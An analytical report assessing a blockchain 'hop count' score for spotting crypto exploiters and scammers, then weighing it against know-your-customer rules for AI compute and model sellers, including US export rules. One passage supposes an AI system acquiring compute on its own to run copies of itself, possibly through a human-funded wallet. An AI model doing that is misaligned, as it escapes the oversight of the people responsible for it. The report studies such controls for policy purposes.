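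Most of these distant wallets probably have no path to an EAI. The number of USDC holders falls from 140,591 at three hops from an EAI to 23,049 at four and 5,921 at five, then jumps to 910,102 in the last category. If the decline had continued, only a few thousand wallets would be six or more hops away. The rest presumably got their money in ways the graph leaves out, such as in another coin or from another blockchain, so their flag reflects the limits of the data more than anything their owners did.

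Circle is inconsistent about the point from which it measures exploiters' distance. In the paper's abstract, 21% of exploiters are more than five hops from any regulated exchange. In the main text, the same 21% are more than five hops from any EAI, which is one hop further out. The summary on Circle's website gives 20% at five hops or more from any exchange. The choice of measure makes little difference for ordinary users because so few wallets are four or five hops from an EAI.

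A second, more important discrepancy is in the paper's reason for stopping the search at five hops. The paper states that this covers 98.2% of people holding at least $10 in USDC, but the counts in its table give 89.2%. If the higher figure were right, only 1.8% of ordinary wallets would be more than five hops away, and the likelihood ratio for that group would be almost 12 instead of 1.9. The table deserves more trust because it lists the actual counts, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

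### Do other attackers keep away from exchanges?

An earlier study supports Circle's finding about exploiters. *SoK* (2022) surveyed attacks up to April 2022 on decentralised finance, meaning financial services that run as software on a blockchain. Attackers need coins before they begin, if only to pay transaction fees. For 261 attackers on Ethereum and a rival network, BNB Smart Chain, the study traced the money that first funded the attacking wallet.

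| Where the first money came from | Attackers | One hop away | Two hops | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised exchange | 128 (49%) | 40 | 23 | 65 |
| Mixer (Tornado Cash or Typhoon Network) | 103 (39%) | 73 | 21 | 9 |
| Mining pool or bridge from another blockchain | 12 (5%) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Unknown | 18 (7%) | | | |

Exchanges had directly funded 40 of the 261, or 15%, which is close to the 17% of Circle's exploiters that were EAIs. Circle dates a tightening of identity checks to May 2022. The attackers in *SoK* were active before then, and Circle's exploiters were active afterward. The similar percentages suggest that stricter checks didn't drive many more attackers away from exchanges, perhaps because most already avoided them. This evidence is weak because the studies cover different networks and measure different things.

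Only 63 of the 261 attackers (24%) were within two hops of an exchange, compared with 88% of Circle's large wallets. These figures give a two-hop rule a likelihood ratio of about 6.5, much better than the one-hop rule, but the true ratio is probably lower because the two sources measured distance differently. *SoK* followed one trail back from each attacker and stopped at any mixer, while Circle looked for the shortest route among all the payments in its graph, which can only make distances shorter. A two-hop rule also loses part of the score's appeal, because whoever withdrew the money may not be the attacker.

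### Scammers whom exchanges pay

The score looks much worse at identifying criminals who persuade people to send them money. *Give and Take* (2024) studied fake giveaways on Twitter and YouTube, in which a scammer promises to return more cryptocurrency than the victim sends. Of 1,309 payments that probably came from victims, 755 (58%) came directly from centralised exchanges. The study suggests that such victims are inexperienced and find it easier to pay from an exchange account than from their own wallet.

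Each of those payments puts the scammer's wallet one hop from an exchange. On Ethereum, a single payment worth $10 would make the wallet an EAI under Circle's definition. That label is supposed to show that an exchange knows who owns the wallet, but here the exchange knows the victim's name and may have no idea who the scammer is.

The direction of payment changes the result here. When the scammers in *Give and Take* moved their money on, only 57 of the 1,363 receiving addresses (4%) carried an exchange's label. Many of the scammers' wallets would look distant and suspicious under Circle's formula, which is based on payments to an exchange, but many would look safe under the text's version. The true share is probably higher than 4%, since 87% of the receiving addresses had no label and some of those may have belonged to exchanges.

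Romance and investment frauds show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei traced money from "pig butchering" scams, in which a stranger befriends or romances a victim online, then steers them into a fake investment. Many of the people sending the messages are held captive in compounds in Southeast Asia. The money often entered the scam networks from Coinbase, Crypto.com and Binance, where ordinary investors have accounts. Between 2021 and 2023, about $5.6 billion a year came from five exchanges open to US users, in some 450,000 payments a year averaging over $12,000. Griffin owns the firm whose tracing tools the study used, and the totals may include other activity by the same networks. But the exact amounts don't affect the main point for the score, which is that victims pay scammers from reputable exchanges.

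Griffin and Mei also counted almost 99,000 payments a year of under $10,000 from these scammers' networks to exchange accounts, many for round sums such as $100 or $500. These look like the small "profits" that scammers pay out early to win a victim's trust. Wrongdoers of this kind therefore have many links to exchanges, in both directions.

Another group starts out close to exchanges simply because it gets its working capital there. *Understanding Rug Pulls* (2023) studied people who sold collections of digital art tokens and then disappeared with the buyers' money. Their main sources of funds were exchanges and OpenSea, the marketplace where they sold the tokens. Exchanges and other services, excluding OpenSea, sent them around $5.8 million. Tornado Cash, the mixer popular with the attackers in *SoK*, sent them less than $8,000.

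Repeat offenders can be at almost any distance from an exchange. *Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* describes a chain of 47 addresses, each of which committed one fraud and then funded the next. If an exchange paid only the first, the score would rise by one with each fraud, and the later wallets would look very suspicious. In other cases, one address directly funded dozens of scam wallets. If an exchange had paid that central address, every scam wallet would be one hop from an EAI, as are a third of ordinary USDC holders.

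The 83% figure applies to exploiters, not to wrongdoers in general. Exploiters attack software and need nothing from an exchange except, perhaps, a little starting money. Scammers need victims, who tend to keep their money on exchanges. Nobody has published the share of scam wallets that are EAIs. If it were above 56%, an EAI label would be weak evidence of guilt.

### Can the exchange name its customer?

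Even when the right person made the withdrawal, the label helps only if the exchange checked that person's identity. Circle's definition doesn't require this. It refers to "verified centralized exchange wallet addresses", but the researchers used public sources to verify only that an address belonged to an exchange. The abstract calls the same businesses "regulated". Circle does acknowledge, as a limitation of its study, that the quality of exchanges' checks may vary a lot between companies and over time.

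The variation was still large after May 2022. KuCoin, a big international exchange, did not require customers to identify themselves until at least July 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The department's charging document called this policy integral to KuCoin's growth since 2017. KuCoin pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business. *Understanding Rug Pulls* lists KuCoin as one of the ten largest sources of funds for the fraudulent sellers of 2021 and 2022. Anyone who traced that money back to KuCoin might have found an account with no name on it.

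Some exchanges have advertised lax identity checks, including Bitzlato, which processed more than $700 million in illicit funds, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder and Majority Owner of Cryptocurrency Exchange Pleads Guilty*. Griffin and Mei note that Binance, a larger exchange, pleaded guilty in November 2023 to disregarding anti-money-laundering laws and agreed to pay more than $4 billion. In December 2025 a peer-to-peer exchange, which matches individual buyers and sellers, admitted conspiring to break the rules on anti-money-laundering programmes, according to Mayer Brown's *Virtual Currency Exchange Pleads Guilty to Criminal Charges* (2025).

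Criminals seem to notice these differences. Griffin and Mei treated exchange accounts that received more than $100,000 from the scam networks as probably the scammers' own. Such accounts were rare at exchanges open to US users and common at Binance, Huobi, OKX and several others that some regard as having loose checks. A withdrawal from any of these gets the same hop count as one from Coinbase.

Counting distance only from exchanges with a good record would make the label more meaningful, but it would also flag more honest people. Customers of every excluded exchange would move further out, including those who live where the approved exchanges don't operate. The list would also have to show when each exchange's checks began. An exchange that introduced checks in 2023 can't necessarily name someone who withdrew coins in 2019, yet Circle's graph gives withdrawals from before and after the change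 equal weight, with no expiry.

### What would change if the score controlled access?

All these measurements, including the 83% figure for exploiters, come from a time when being an EAI brought no benefit, so exploiters had no reason to seek the status. If access to something valuable depended on it, many of them would try to get it, and it costs little compared with the sums they steal.

If half of the 358 exploiters who now fail the check got the label, only about 42% of exploiters would still fail, slightly fewer than the 44% of ordinary large wallets that do, so the flag would no longer help identify exploiters. Some ordinary users who now fail would also make a withdrawal from an exchange in order to pass. This would improve the score, but probably not by much among people who rarely use cryptocurrency.

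Circle would answer that an exploiter who qualifies through his own exchange account is deterred because he has given investigators his name. It compares its result to a separating equilibrium, where honest and dishonest people choose differently because the same choice has worse consequences for the dishonest. That is a reasonable hope when the exchange checks identities carefully and the person who withdraws the funds is also the one using the wallet. The evidence on scams and weak exchanges shows that one or the other of these conditions often fails, and a sample of people who had no reason to qualify can't show what they would do if they had one.

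The authors acknowledge that being close to an exchange doesn't prove that someone is honest, that some legitimate users operate far from one, and that their list of exchange wallets may be incomplete. A thief who robs an exchange receives money directly from it and would become an EAI, so the authors recommend excluding such wallets by hand. They also expect patterns of use to change and call for studies that follow the score over time.

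Their main defence is that the score is meant to inform decisions, not to ban wallets. A lender, for example, could ask the owners of distant wallets for more collateral. This defence fits the evidence better than the abstract's claim that access control based on EAIs could prevent most of the exploits studied. Preventing them would mean refusing the wallets that fail, which number 4.8 million, more than half of all wallets holding USDC.

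The score is easier to justify as one signal among several. If a firm starts from odds of 1 in 2,800 that a customer is an exploiter, seeing the customer's wallet fail raises those odds to 1 in 1,500. The firm would still need other evidence about 1,500 times more likely to appear for an exploiter than for an ordinary user before it considered guilt as likely as innocence. It would need much less evidence to ask a flagged customer for one more document, but it would also be asking 44% of its honest large customers for one.

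## What does a seller of AI compute or model access need to know about a customer?

Circle measured how well distance from an exchange separates thieves from other wallet owners. An AI seller often needs a different fact. A cloud company may have to find out whether a customer's parent company is in China, for example, and that has nothing to do with whether the customer is honest. The rules and proposals made since 2023 involve five facts about a customer:

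- Accountability: if the customer does harm, whether anyone can find the person responsible.
- Group membership: whether the customer belongs to a group that the seller may not serve, because of nationality, ownership or a place on an official list.
- Duplicate accounts: whether two accounts belong to the same customer.
- Total use: how much computing power or model access the customer gets across all its accounts.
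- Purpose: what the customer does with it.

A seller can know some of these facts without the others. Billing records show how much an account uses even if the seller doesn't know whose it is. A passport shows a person's identity and nationality but not what they plan to do, and an employee's passport doesn't show who owns the company. A limit on a customer's total use is easy to evade if the seller can't recognise a customer who opens a second account.

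### Egan and Heim's scheme for rented chips

In October 2022 the US restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from cloud providers, and US providers had no duty to check who their customers were. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed closing this gap with customer checks like those banks carry out. Microsoft had already called for something similar, but Egan and Heim worked out what a scheme would involve. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers, partly because US companies would lose business and China would be pushed towards its own suppliers. They also thought rented chips were easier to control than exported ones, which can't be recalled, because a provider can see how much each customer uses and cut off access at any time.

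The scheme would apply only to customers whose total computation passed a threshold, at first roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Providers already record chip-hours for billing, and can multiply them by the chip's speed to get the total number of operations. A customer who ran 1,000 chips for 1,000 hours, at 10^15 operations per second each, would use 3.6 × 10^24 operations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending service for anyone who reached it without passing the checks. They expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, since customers usually have to negotiate for thousands of chips in advance and most would be far below or far above the threshold.

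A company above the threshold would have to provide proof of incorporation and a list of its directors. Its key staff and its beneficial owners (people who control the company or own at least 25% of it) would have to give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers. The provider would check the names against US sanctions lists and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. It would also look for links to countries of concern, such as board members with ties there or large flows of data.

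One of the proposed warning signs involves tracing money. If the source of a customer's funding were unclear, the provider might require an explanation and cut off access if none came. But Egan and Heim meant this to supplement the names and ID numbers, not replace them.

Egan and Heim compared duplicate accounts to a problem in banking. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise split a large project among several accounts or several cloud companies. Egan and Heim expected each provider to catch customers who posed as several people. To catch customers who used several providers, those companies would have to share information, which US competition law might restrict. Private set intersection could help, because it lets two companies find the customers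 they have in common without revealing the rest. It works only if both companies hold a matching identifier, such as a tax number. A hop count can't serve as one, because millions of wallets have the same count.

A customer's purpose is the hardest fact to establish. A provider can ask customers what they are doing but can't always check the answer, because some cloud services encrypt the work. Nor can it always tell from the number of chips alone, since training a model and running a finished one can both take many. Egan and Heim suggested relying on indirect signs that a provider can see without reading the customer's data, such as how many chips a customer orders, how they are connected and how long they run.

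They also wanted the checks to confirm that each customer was a legal entity, in case an AI system tried to acquire computing power on its own, for instance to run copies of itself. Distance from an exchange would be a poor safeguard against this, because a person could withdraw coins from an exchange into a wallet that an AI system controlled. That wallet would be one hop from the exchange and would qualify as an EAI.

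Egan and Heim's scheme would hardly affect most of the people who now object to showing their passports. They recognised that smaller models could also help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, but left those risks to other safeguards, because checking everyone would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. The customers they wanted to check spend tens of millions of dollars. A company spending that much already gives its bank most of the same information, so a check without documents would benefit it very little.

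### The US cloud proposal of January 2024

The US government then proposed checks on far more customers. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) covered foreign customers of US cloud providers however little they bought, including those on free trials. It applied to services on which customers can run software they choose, which clearly includes rented AI chips but probably not ordinary API access, where the seller decides which model runs.

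Under the proposal, a provider would first have determined whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were "U.S. persons", a category that included citizens, permanent residents, US companies and anyone located in the country. If they were, no further requirements would have applied. But Americans would still have faced questions, because the provider would have had to take reasonable care to establish the true identity of anyone who claimed to qualify.

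Under the Department of Commerce's proposal, foreign customers would have had to give their names, addresses, email addresses and phone numbers. Providers would also have recorded the IP addresses customers connected from and how they paid, including the wallet address if they paid in cryptocurrency. The wallet address would thus have been recorded in addition to the owner's name. Providers would have kept these records for at least two years after an account was closed or last used.

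The proposal left some room for a graph-distance score because it let providers verify identity by "non-documentary methods", without necessarily seeing a passport. But providers still had to form a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was, and a distance of one hop from an exchange shows only that the exchange might know.

The department could also exempt a provider from the identity programme if the provider had a good enough system for detecting and preventing abuse. Such a system would check for "red flags" and might, for example, restrict suspicious customers to trusted methods of payment. A long distance from any exchange could plausibly count as a red flag. This exemption is the closest any of these rules comes to accepting evidence about customers' behaviour instead of their names.

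Under the proposal, even an exempt provider would have had to file a report if it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. It would have had 15 days to submit the names of the customer and its ultimate owner, the expected number of operations, the dates of the training run and the customer's security measures. Foreign resellers would have had to run the same identity checks and pass on the same reports. The proposal's only requirement on duplicate accounts was that providers describe how they would stop customers who had failed verification from opening new accounts.

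The proposal was still unfinished in March 2025, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, and the department does not appear to have completed it since. The identity checks were based on an executive order on malicious cyber activity that President Trump signed in 2021. The reports on training runs lost their basis in January 2025, when Trump revoked a separate executive order on AI.

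### Export controls reach rented chips

The Commerce Department also runs US export controls, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent a chip in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to it in China.

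The Remote Access Security Act would change the underlying law to let the Commerce Department control the remote use of a chip as well as its shipment. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, mentioned a bill, possibly this one, that was still pending in the Senate on 17 November. Later regulations, rather than the act itself, would specify what a cloud company must find out about its customers.

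The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added conditions to the sale of chips in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it possible to obtain licences to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The Chinese buyer has to run "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. The exporter has to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, along with any whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of their chain of ownership) has its headquarters there.

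The main change came on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect. It is an interim final rule, so it is already in force while the public comments on it. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

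Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. "Significant" means an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

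TPP measures how much computing a chip can do per second. The formula is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the 2 in the formula counts the multiplication and the addition separately. The bit length is the size of the numbers. An H200 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. It can do about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Under the export regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, the TPP of equipment with several chips is the sum of the chips' TPPs, so a TPP of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 760 H200s.

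Suppose a data centre in Norway orders 2,000 H200s and plans to rent 900 of them to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company. That is about 14.3 million TPP, so a supplier who knows of the plan needs a licence. If the subsidiary plans to rent only 300, the supplier doesn't need one under this part of the rule. If the subsidiary later increases its order to 900, the data centre's operator has to get a licence.

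The BIS threshold limits capacity at any one time, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold limits total compute over time. A customer with 750 H200s for a year stays under the BIS threshold, and a customer with 800 for a week exceeds it, although the first uses almost fifty times as much compute. The capacity limit is simpler to check because an operator needs to know only how many chips it has made available and to whom.

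Morrison Foerster notes that the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as one system, so splitting an order among data centres doesn't necessarily avoid it. It is less clear whether each customer's use counts separately. BIS refers in different passages to computing power for "an entity" and for "companies", so a cautious operator would add up the use of every customer from the restricted countries.

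To do that, an operator has to know who owns its customers. Four companies that each rent 200 H200s have about 12.7 million TPP between them. That total is over the threshold if all four have Chinese parents, but the threshold doesn't apply if none do. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership and control. Data centres that were already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

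The rule also makes it risky for a seller to avoid learning about a customer. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignored the facts. A cloud company that replaced ownership checks with a hop count might therefore be worse off than one that asked and received a false answer. Morales reported that Nvidia has warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

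The customer's purpose matters too, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what an online shop or social network shows its users. An operator that relies on the exemption has to know that its customer is running a recommender system and not training a language model on the same chips, which again raises the difficulty Egan and Heim described.

Finally, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end customer is, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US. According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, US companies have to file monthly reports to use this exception. The exception also depends on where a company has its headquarters, which a supplier can check in company records but generally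 not in a payment record.

### The June 2026 order against foreign users

The Commerce Department's June order, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, depended on nationality rather than ownership. The department lifted the order on 30 June.

Techzine's explanation, that Anthropic couldn't immediately verify its users, is plausible because a software company's usual records don't show nationality. A billing or internet address shows roughly where someone is, so a Canadian living in Boston would look American. To keep the models available to Americans, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship from every American who wanted to use them, including people whose conduct gave no cause for concern.

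The government's definitions of an outsider also vary. A Canadian engineer who lives in Boston and works for the US subsidiary of a Chinese company would be a US person under the 2024 cloud proposal when she opened a personal account, because she is in the country. She could not use Fable 5 under the June order. Her nationality wouldn't matter under the November rule, but if her employer rented chips in an overseas data centre, the employer's use would count towards the threshold because its parent is Chinese. A seller that had to follow all three would need to know her location, her citizenship and her employer's ownership, and could not infer any of them from the other two.

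### What a hop count would contribute

The table shows how far each rule or proposal requires the five facts.

| Fact | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Department of Commerce proposal, 2024 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Names and ID numbers of owners and key staff | Names, contact details and payment source of foreign customers | Not required | Not required separately |
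| Group membership | Official lists and ties to countries of concern | Whether the customer or a beneficial owner is foreign | Nationality of each user | Headquarters of the customer and its ultimate parent |
| Duplicate accounts | Fraud checks and sharing between providers | Steps to stop unverified customers from returning | Not required | Only through ownership checks |
| Total use | Total operations | Operations in reportable training runs | Not required | Capacity above 12,000,000 TPP |
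| Purpose | Customer's statement, compared with usage | Whether a training run could produce a model useful for cyberattacks | Not required | Whether the use is a recommender system |

All four involve membership of a group, which distance from an exchange can't establish. A student in Ohio and a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can withdraw coins from the same exchange and both be one hop away. A seller could do a little better by measuring distance only from exchanges that accept nobody but US residents. One hop would then be some evidence that the person who made the withdrawal lives in the US. But foreigners also live in the US, and companies there can have foreign parents, so this evidence would not have satisfied the June order and would not satisfy the November rule. Honest customers outside the US would also end up further away.

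Distance doesn't reveal duplicate accounts either. An exchange typically pays many customers from the same few wallets, so two accounts that received money from one of those wallets need not have the same owner. The exchange could check whether they do, but only by looking up the owners' names. Once the seller knows which accounts belong to a customer, it has to work out the customer's total use from its own records. Distance also doesn't reveal purpose, because it is the same whether the customer is patching software or breaking into it.

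That leaves accountability, which Circle designed its score to measure, but the score is of limited help even there. Weak exchanges and scam payments already undermine it for wallets, and an AI seller also has to allow for employers and resellers, who may withdraw the money that pays for somebody else's use of a model.

A score like this could therefore help a seller that can choose its own checks and mainly wants to deter abuse. But a data centre that has to find out whether a customer's ultimate parent is in China would need the same company records for every customer, even those one hop from an exchange.

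## Why does AI use leave no transfer graph?

Even a seller that only wants to deter abuse needs a network in which to count hops. A blockchain supplies one because payments on it join one user's account to another's. A request to a model or an hour on a rented chip involves only the customer and the seller, so the seller's usage records don't join customers to each other. (A payment card, a device or an owner can connect two accounts, but those are facts about the customers, not about their use of AI.)

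### What AI companies record

When a customer's program calls a Claude model, Anthropic counts the tokens, the short pieces of text that AI companies bill for. An administrator at the customer's company can use Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* to look up these counts by the minute, hour or day and break them down by model, API key and workspace (a subdivision of the account). A typical entry shows that a key sent 2,000 tokens to a model at 14:05 and received 500. Unlike a blockchain entry, which shows that one wallet paid another, it has no field for a second customer because only one customer takes part.

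Companies may also keep the text of requests and replies, mainly to look for misuse. The table lists the standard retention periods, taken from OpenAI's guide to API data, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, and Google's cloud documentation and *Abuse monitoring*.

| Service | Text the company keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Claude API, most models | None by default | |
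| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and responses | 30 days |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Prompts that look suspicious to automated checks | Up to 90 days |
| Google Cloud, the strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models | Prompts and responses | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini API for developers | Prompts, added context and responses | 55 days |

If Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for longer than usual, up to two years, and, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the systems' scores for up to seven. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer some business customers zero data retention, which means they don't store the text after sending the reply. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information separately from the text. Months after a request, a company may therefore know how many tokens an account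 used but not what the account used them for.

Cloud companies that rent out chips know even less about content. They normally can't inspect a customer's code or data, because they design their services to prevent it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) lists what they do collect, based on interviews and privacy policies. They have customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. They also record which hardware each customer requested and for how many hours, along with its power use and the traffic between machines. These records are more reliable about how much a customer uses than about who the customer is, because customers can fake many of their personal details but would find it very hard to falsify the hours and hardware.

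### Why every account gets the same score

Suppose a model company has four customers. A graph of its usage records is a star, with the company in the middle, one line to each customer, and no lines between customers. Every customer is one hop from the company, whether they are a student or a criminal and however many requests they have sent.

A score that is the same for everyone can't help to tell people apart:

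P(one hop | wrongdoer) = P(one hop | ordinary user) = 1

likelihood ratio = 1 / 1 = 1

Even Circle's weak flag had a ratio of about 1.9. Moving the cut-off doesn't help either, because any cut-off admits everyone or nobody.

More elaborate scores have the same problem. One such score sets each party's risk to the average of its neighbours' risks. If the company knows that one customer is a criminal, with a risk fixed at 1, and that another is honest, with a risk fixed at 0, the company's own score settles at 0.5. Every other customer's only neighbour is the company, so their scores also settle at 0.5, however many customers there are.

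The company could instead measure each customer's distance from customers who have passed an identity check. Checked customers would score zero and everyone else would score two, because the shortest route from an unchecked customer to a checked one runs through the company. The score would therefore add nothing to the company's own list of checked customers.

Adding a second company changes the scores without making them more useful. Suppose company X checks its customers, company Y doesn't, and one person buys from both. If the companies merged their records and recognised that person, all of Y's other customers would be three hops from X, by way of Y and the shared customer. They would all have the same score, and all of them would lose it if the shared customer's account disappeared from the records. The route also doesn't mean much, because the people on it have bought from the same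 company but never dealt with each other.

A cryptocurrency exchange is also the centre of a star, with thousands of wallets one hop away. But the owners of those wallets pay other people, who pay others in turn, so distances from the exchange vary. AI usage records show almost nothing beyond that first hop.

### Customers behind a reseller

Resellers are the main exception. Suppose a model company has 99 direct customers and one reseller with 900 customers of its own. The company's models have 999 users, but its records show 100 accounts, all one hop away. The reseller's 900 customers appear as a single node, and approving the reseller lets all of them in.

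Some resellers pass on a little information about their customers. An app that uses OpenRouter, a model router, can attach an identifier to each of its users' requests, which OpenRouter scrambles before passing it on. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, requests without an identifier reach the model company under a single identity for the whole account, so a block that one person triggers can affect everyone who uses the app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* also recommends such identifiers to companies that build products on its models, but OpenAI doesn't require them.

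Anthropic has a more detailed system, described in *User Profiles*. A platform can register each of its end customers, or each company to which it resells Claude, and mark requests with the customer's profile. A profile can include a name, a country, a scrambled email address and the date the customer joined the platform. The platform supplies these details and Anthropic does not verify them, according to *List User Profiles*. A dishonest reseller could therefore split one customer across several profiles or combine several customers into one. Platforms can also send customers to Anthropic's verification portal, but that means going back to checking customers individually.

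If the reseller in the example truthfully reported all 900 of its customers, they would be two hops away and the direct customers would be one. The score might then be slightly informative, for instance if people the company had banned tended to come back through resellers. But it would only show whether someone had bought through a reseller, which the company could already see from the reseller's account.

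The resellers that matter most for abuse are the least likely to report anything. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*. These services sell access to well-known models on the reseller's own credentials, often in countries that the model companies don't serve, and don't disclose where they get it. The study found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17. Eleven used open-source software that supports further resale, so one reseller can supply another, and the model company may see only the first.

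Even a full set of records from these sellers could be wrong. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 connections to models from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that the model was the one advertised. A customer who appeared to be two hops from OpenAI might never have reached an OpenAI model.

### How AI use differs from a payment

Records of AI use don't add layers of transfers as a blockchain does, because customers generally can't pass on what they buy. The owner of a coin can pay it to someone else, but a customer who buys an hour on a chip uses it up. Without a fixed quantity that moves between accounts, the haircut and first-in-first-out rules have nothing to divide. A customer can pass on access by lending an API key to a friend, but the company would see only more requests from the same key.

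Customers keep the output, such as a piece of software, and can give copies to anyone. Copying leaves no record because the recipient doesn't need one. Someone who accepts a coin needs the ledger to show that the sender no longer has it, since the sender could otherwise spend it twice, but software runs whether or not the sender kept a copy. Fifty people could have the software while the AI company's records showed one account. The same applies to a model that a customer trains on rented chips and then downloads.

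Existing records of AI use are private and scattered, unlike those on a public blockchain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that cloud companies' usage records cover only their own customers and exclude chips that organisations run on their own premises. Somebody who plans a fraud with one company's model and writes the messages with another's leaves only part of the evidence with each company. Even the records for a single model can be split. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained text stays in the cloud company's environment, although customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google must agree to share it with Anthropic.

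A theft of coins is a transfer, so the ledger records it. The victim can identify the transaction, and an analyst can start from there. Most harm people do with AI happens outside the AI company's records, for example in a victim's inbox. Someone who pays a fake invoice may not know that a model wrote it, let alone which account was used. An analyst measuring distance from known offenders would therefore have few known accounts to start from.

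Some misuse does appear in the records. If an attacker has a model carry out a break-in step by step, the requests are part of the crime, and the company's safety systems may flag them. If a customer exceeds a limit on computing power, the excess appears in the cloud company's own billing system. But in both cases the evidence concerns that customer's activity, and the seller can act on it without a transfer graph.

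The last difference is that a thief still has to cash out stolen coins, which a regulated exchange can refuse, while an AI user needs no further permission once the output arrives. The provider can close the account, but that only prevents further requests. A long job gives it more opportunities to intervene, but it still has to notice the problem before the job finishes, because nobody who receives the output later has to check where it came from.

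### Could AI companies create such a record?

A supporter of graph-distance scoring could reply that these gaps are a matter of choice. Banks' records are also private and scattered, yet banks share warning signs to catch fraud. AI companies could likewise keep more logs and share them.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a scheme in which cloud companies would report each large customer's total computation on rented chips twice a year to US export officials or approved auditors. The companies would calculate this total much as Egan and Heim proposed, but would also account for how much of the chips' peak speed the customer used. To catch customers who split a job among several cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald add a platform, modelled on those banks use, where the companies would share information. They rate the reports as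 moderately effective and "relatively invasive".

Such reports would help with limits on total use, but they wouldn't create a transfer graph, because the shared records would still link customers only to cloud companies. Customers who rent from three of these companies would be one hop from each, whether or not they are honest.

To link customers to each other, AI companies would have to record where outputs go. They would need to keep a fingerprint of every prompt and reply, with the account and time, and recognise the same customer at different companies. Resellers would have to do the same for their own customers. If text that a model wrote for customer A later appeared in a prompt from customer B, the record would show a link from A to B.

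Part of the technology needed to link customers exists. Under its documentation, Google may turn logged text from its frontier models into "anonymized shingles" to look for abuse. Shingles are short, overlapping fragments of text that software can compare to find nearly identical passages. The documentation doesn't mention using them to link customers, but a company that wanted to could start with something similar.

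Links inferred from matching text would often be misleading. Two programmers who pasted the same public code into their prompts would look connected, and so would a blogger and any reader who asked a model to summarise the blog. A criminal could avoid a link by rewording the text. An accomplice who ran a harmful program without showing it to a model would not appear at all.

A link also wouldn't help anyone identify the recipient. If A's text turns up in B's prompt, A may have no idea who B is, so B's closeness to a customer who has shown a passport wouldn't make B easier to find.

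Customers would lose a lot of privacy. The companies would have to share information derived from customers' text and keep it for much longer than 30 days, since a link can only appear when somebody reuses the text. Many business customers already object to less sharing and retention than this. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that for many organisations, letting an AI provider keep sensitive text would conflict with their security obligations or their promises to the people they serve.

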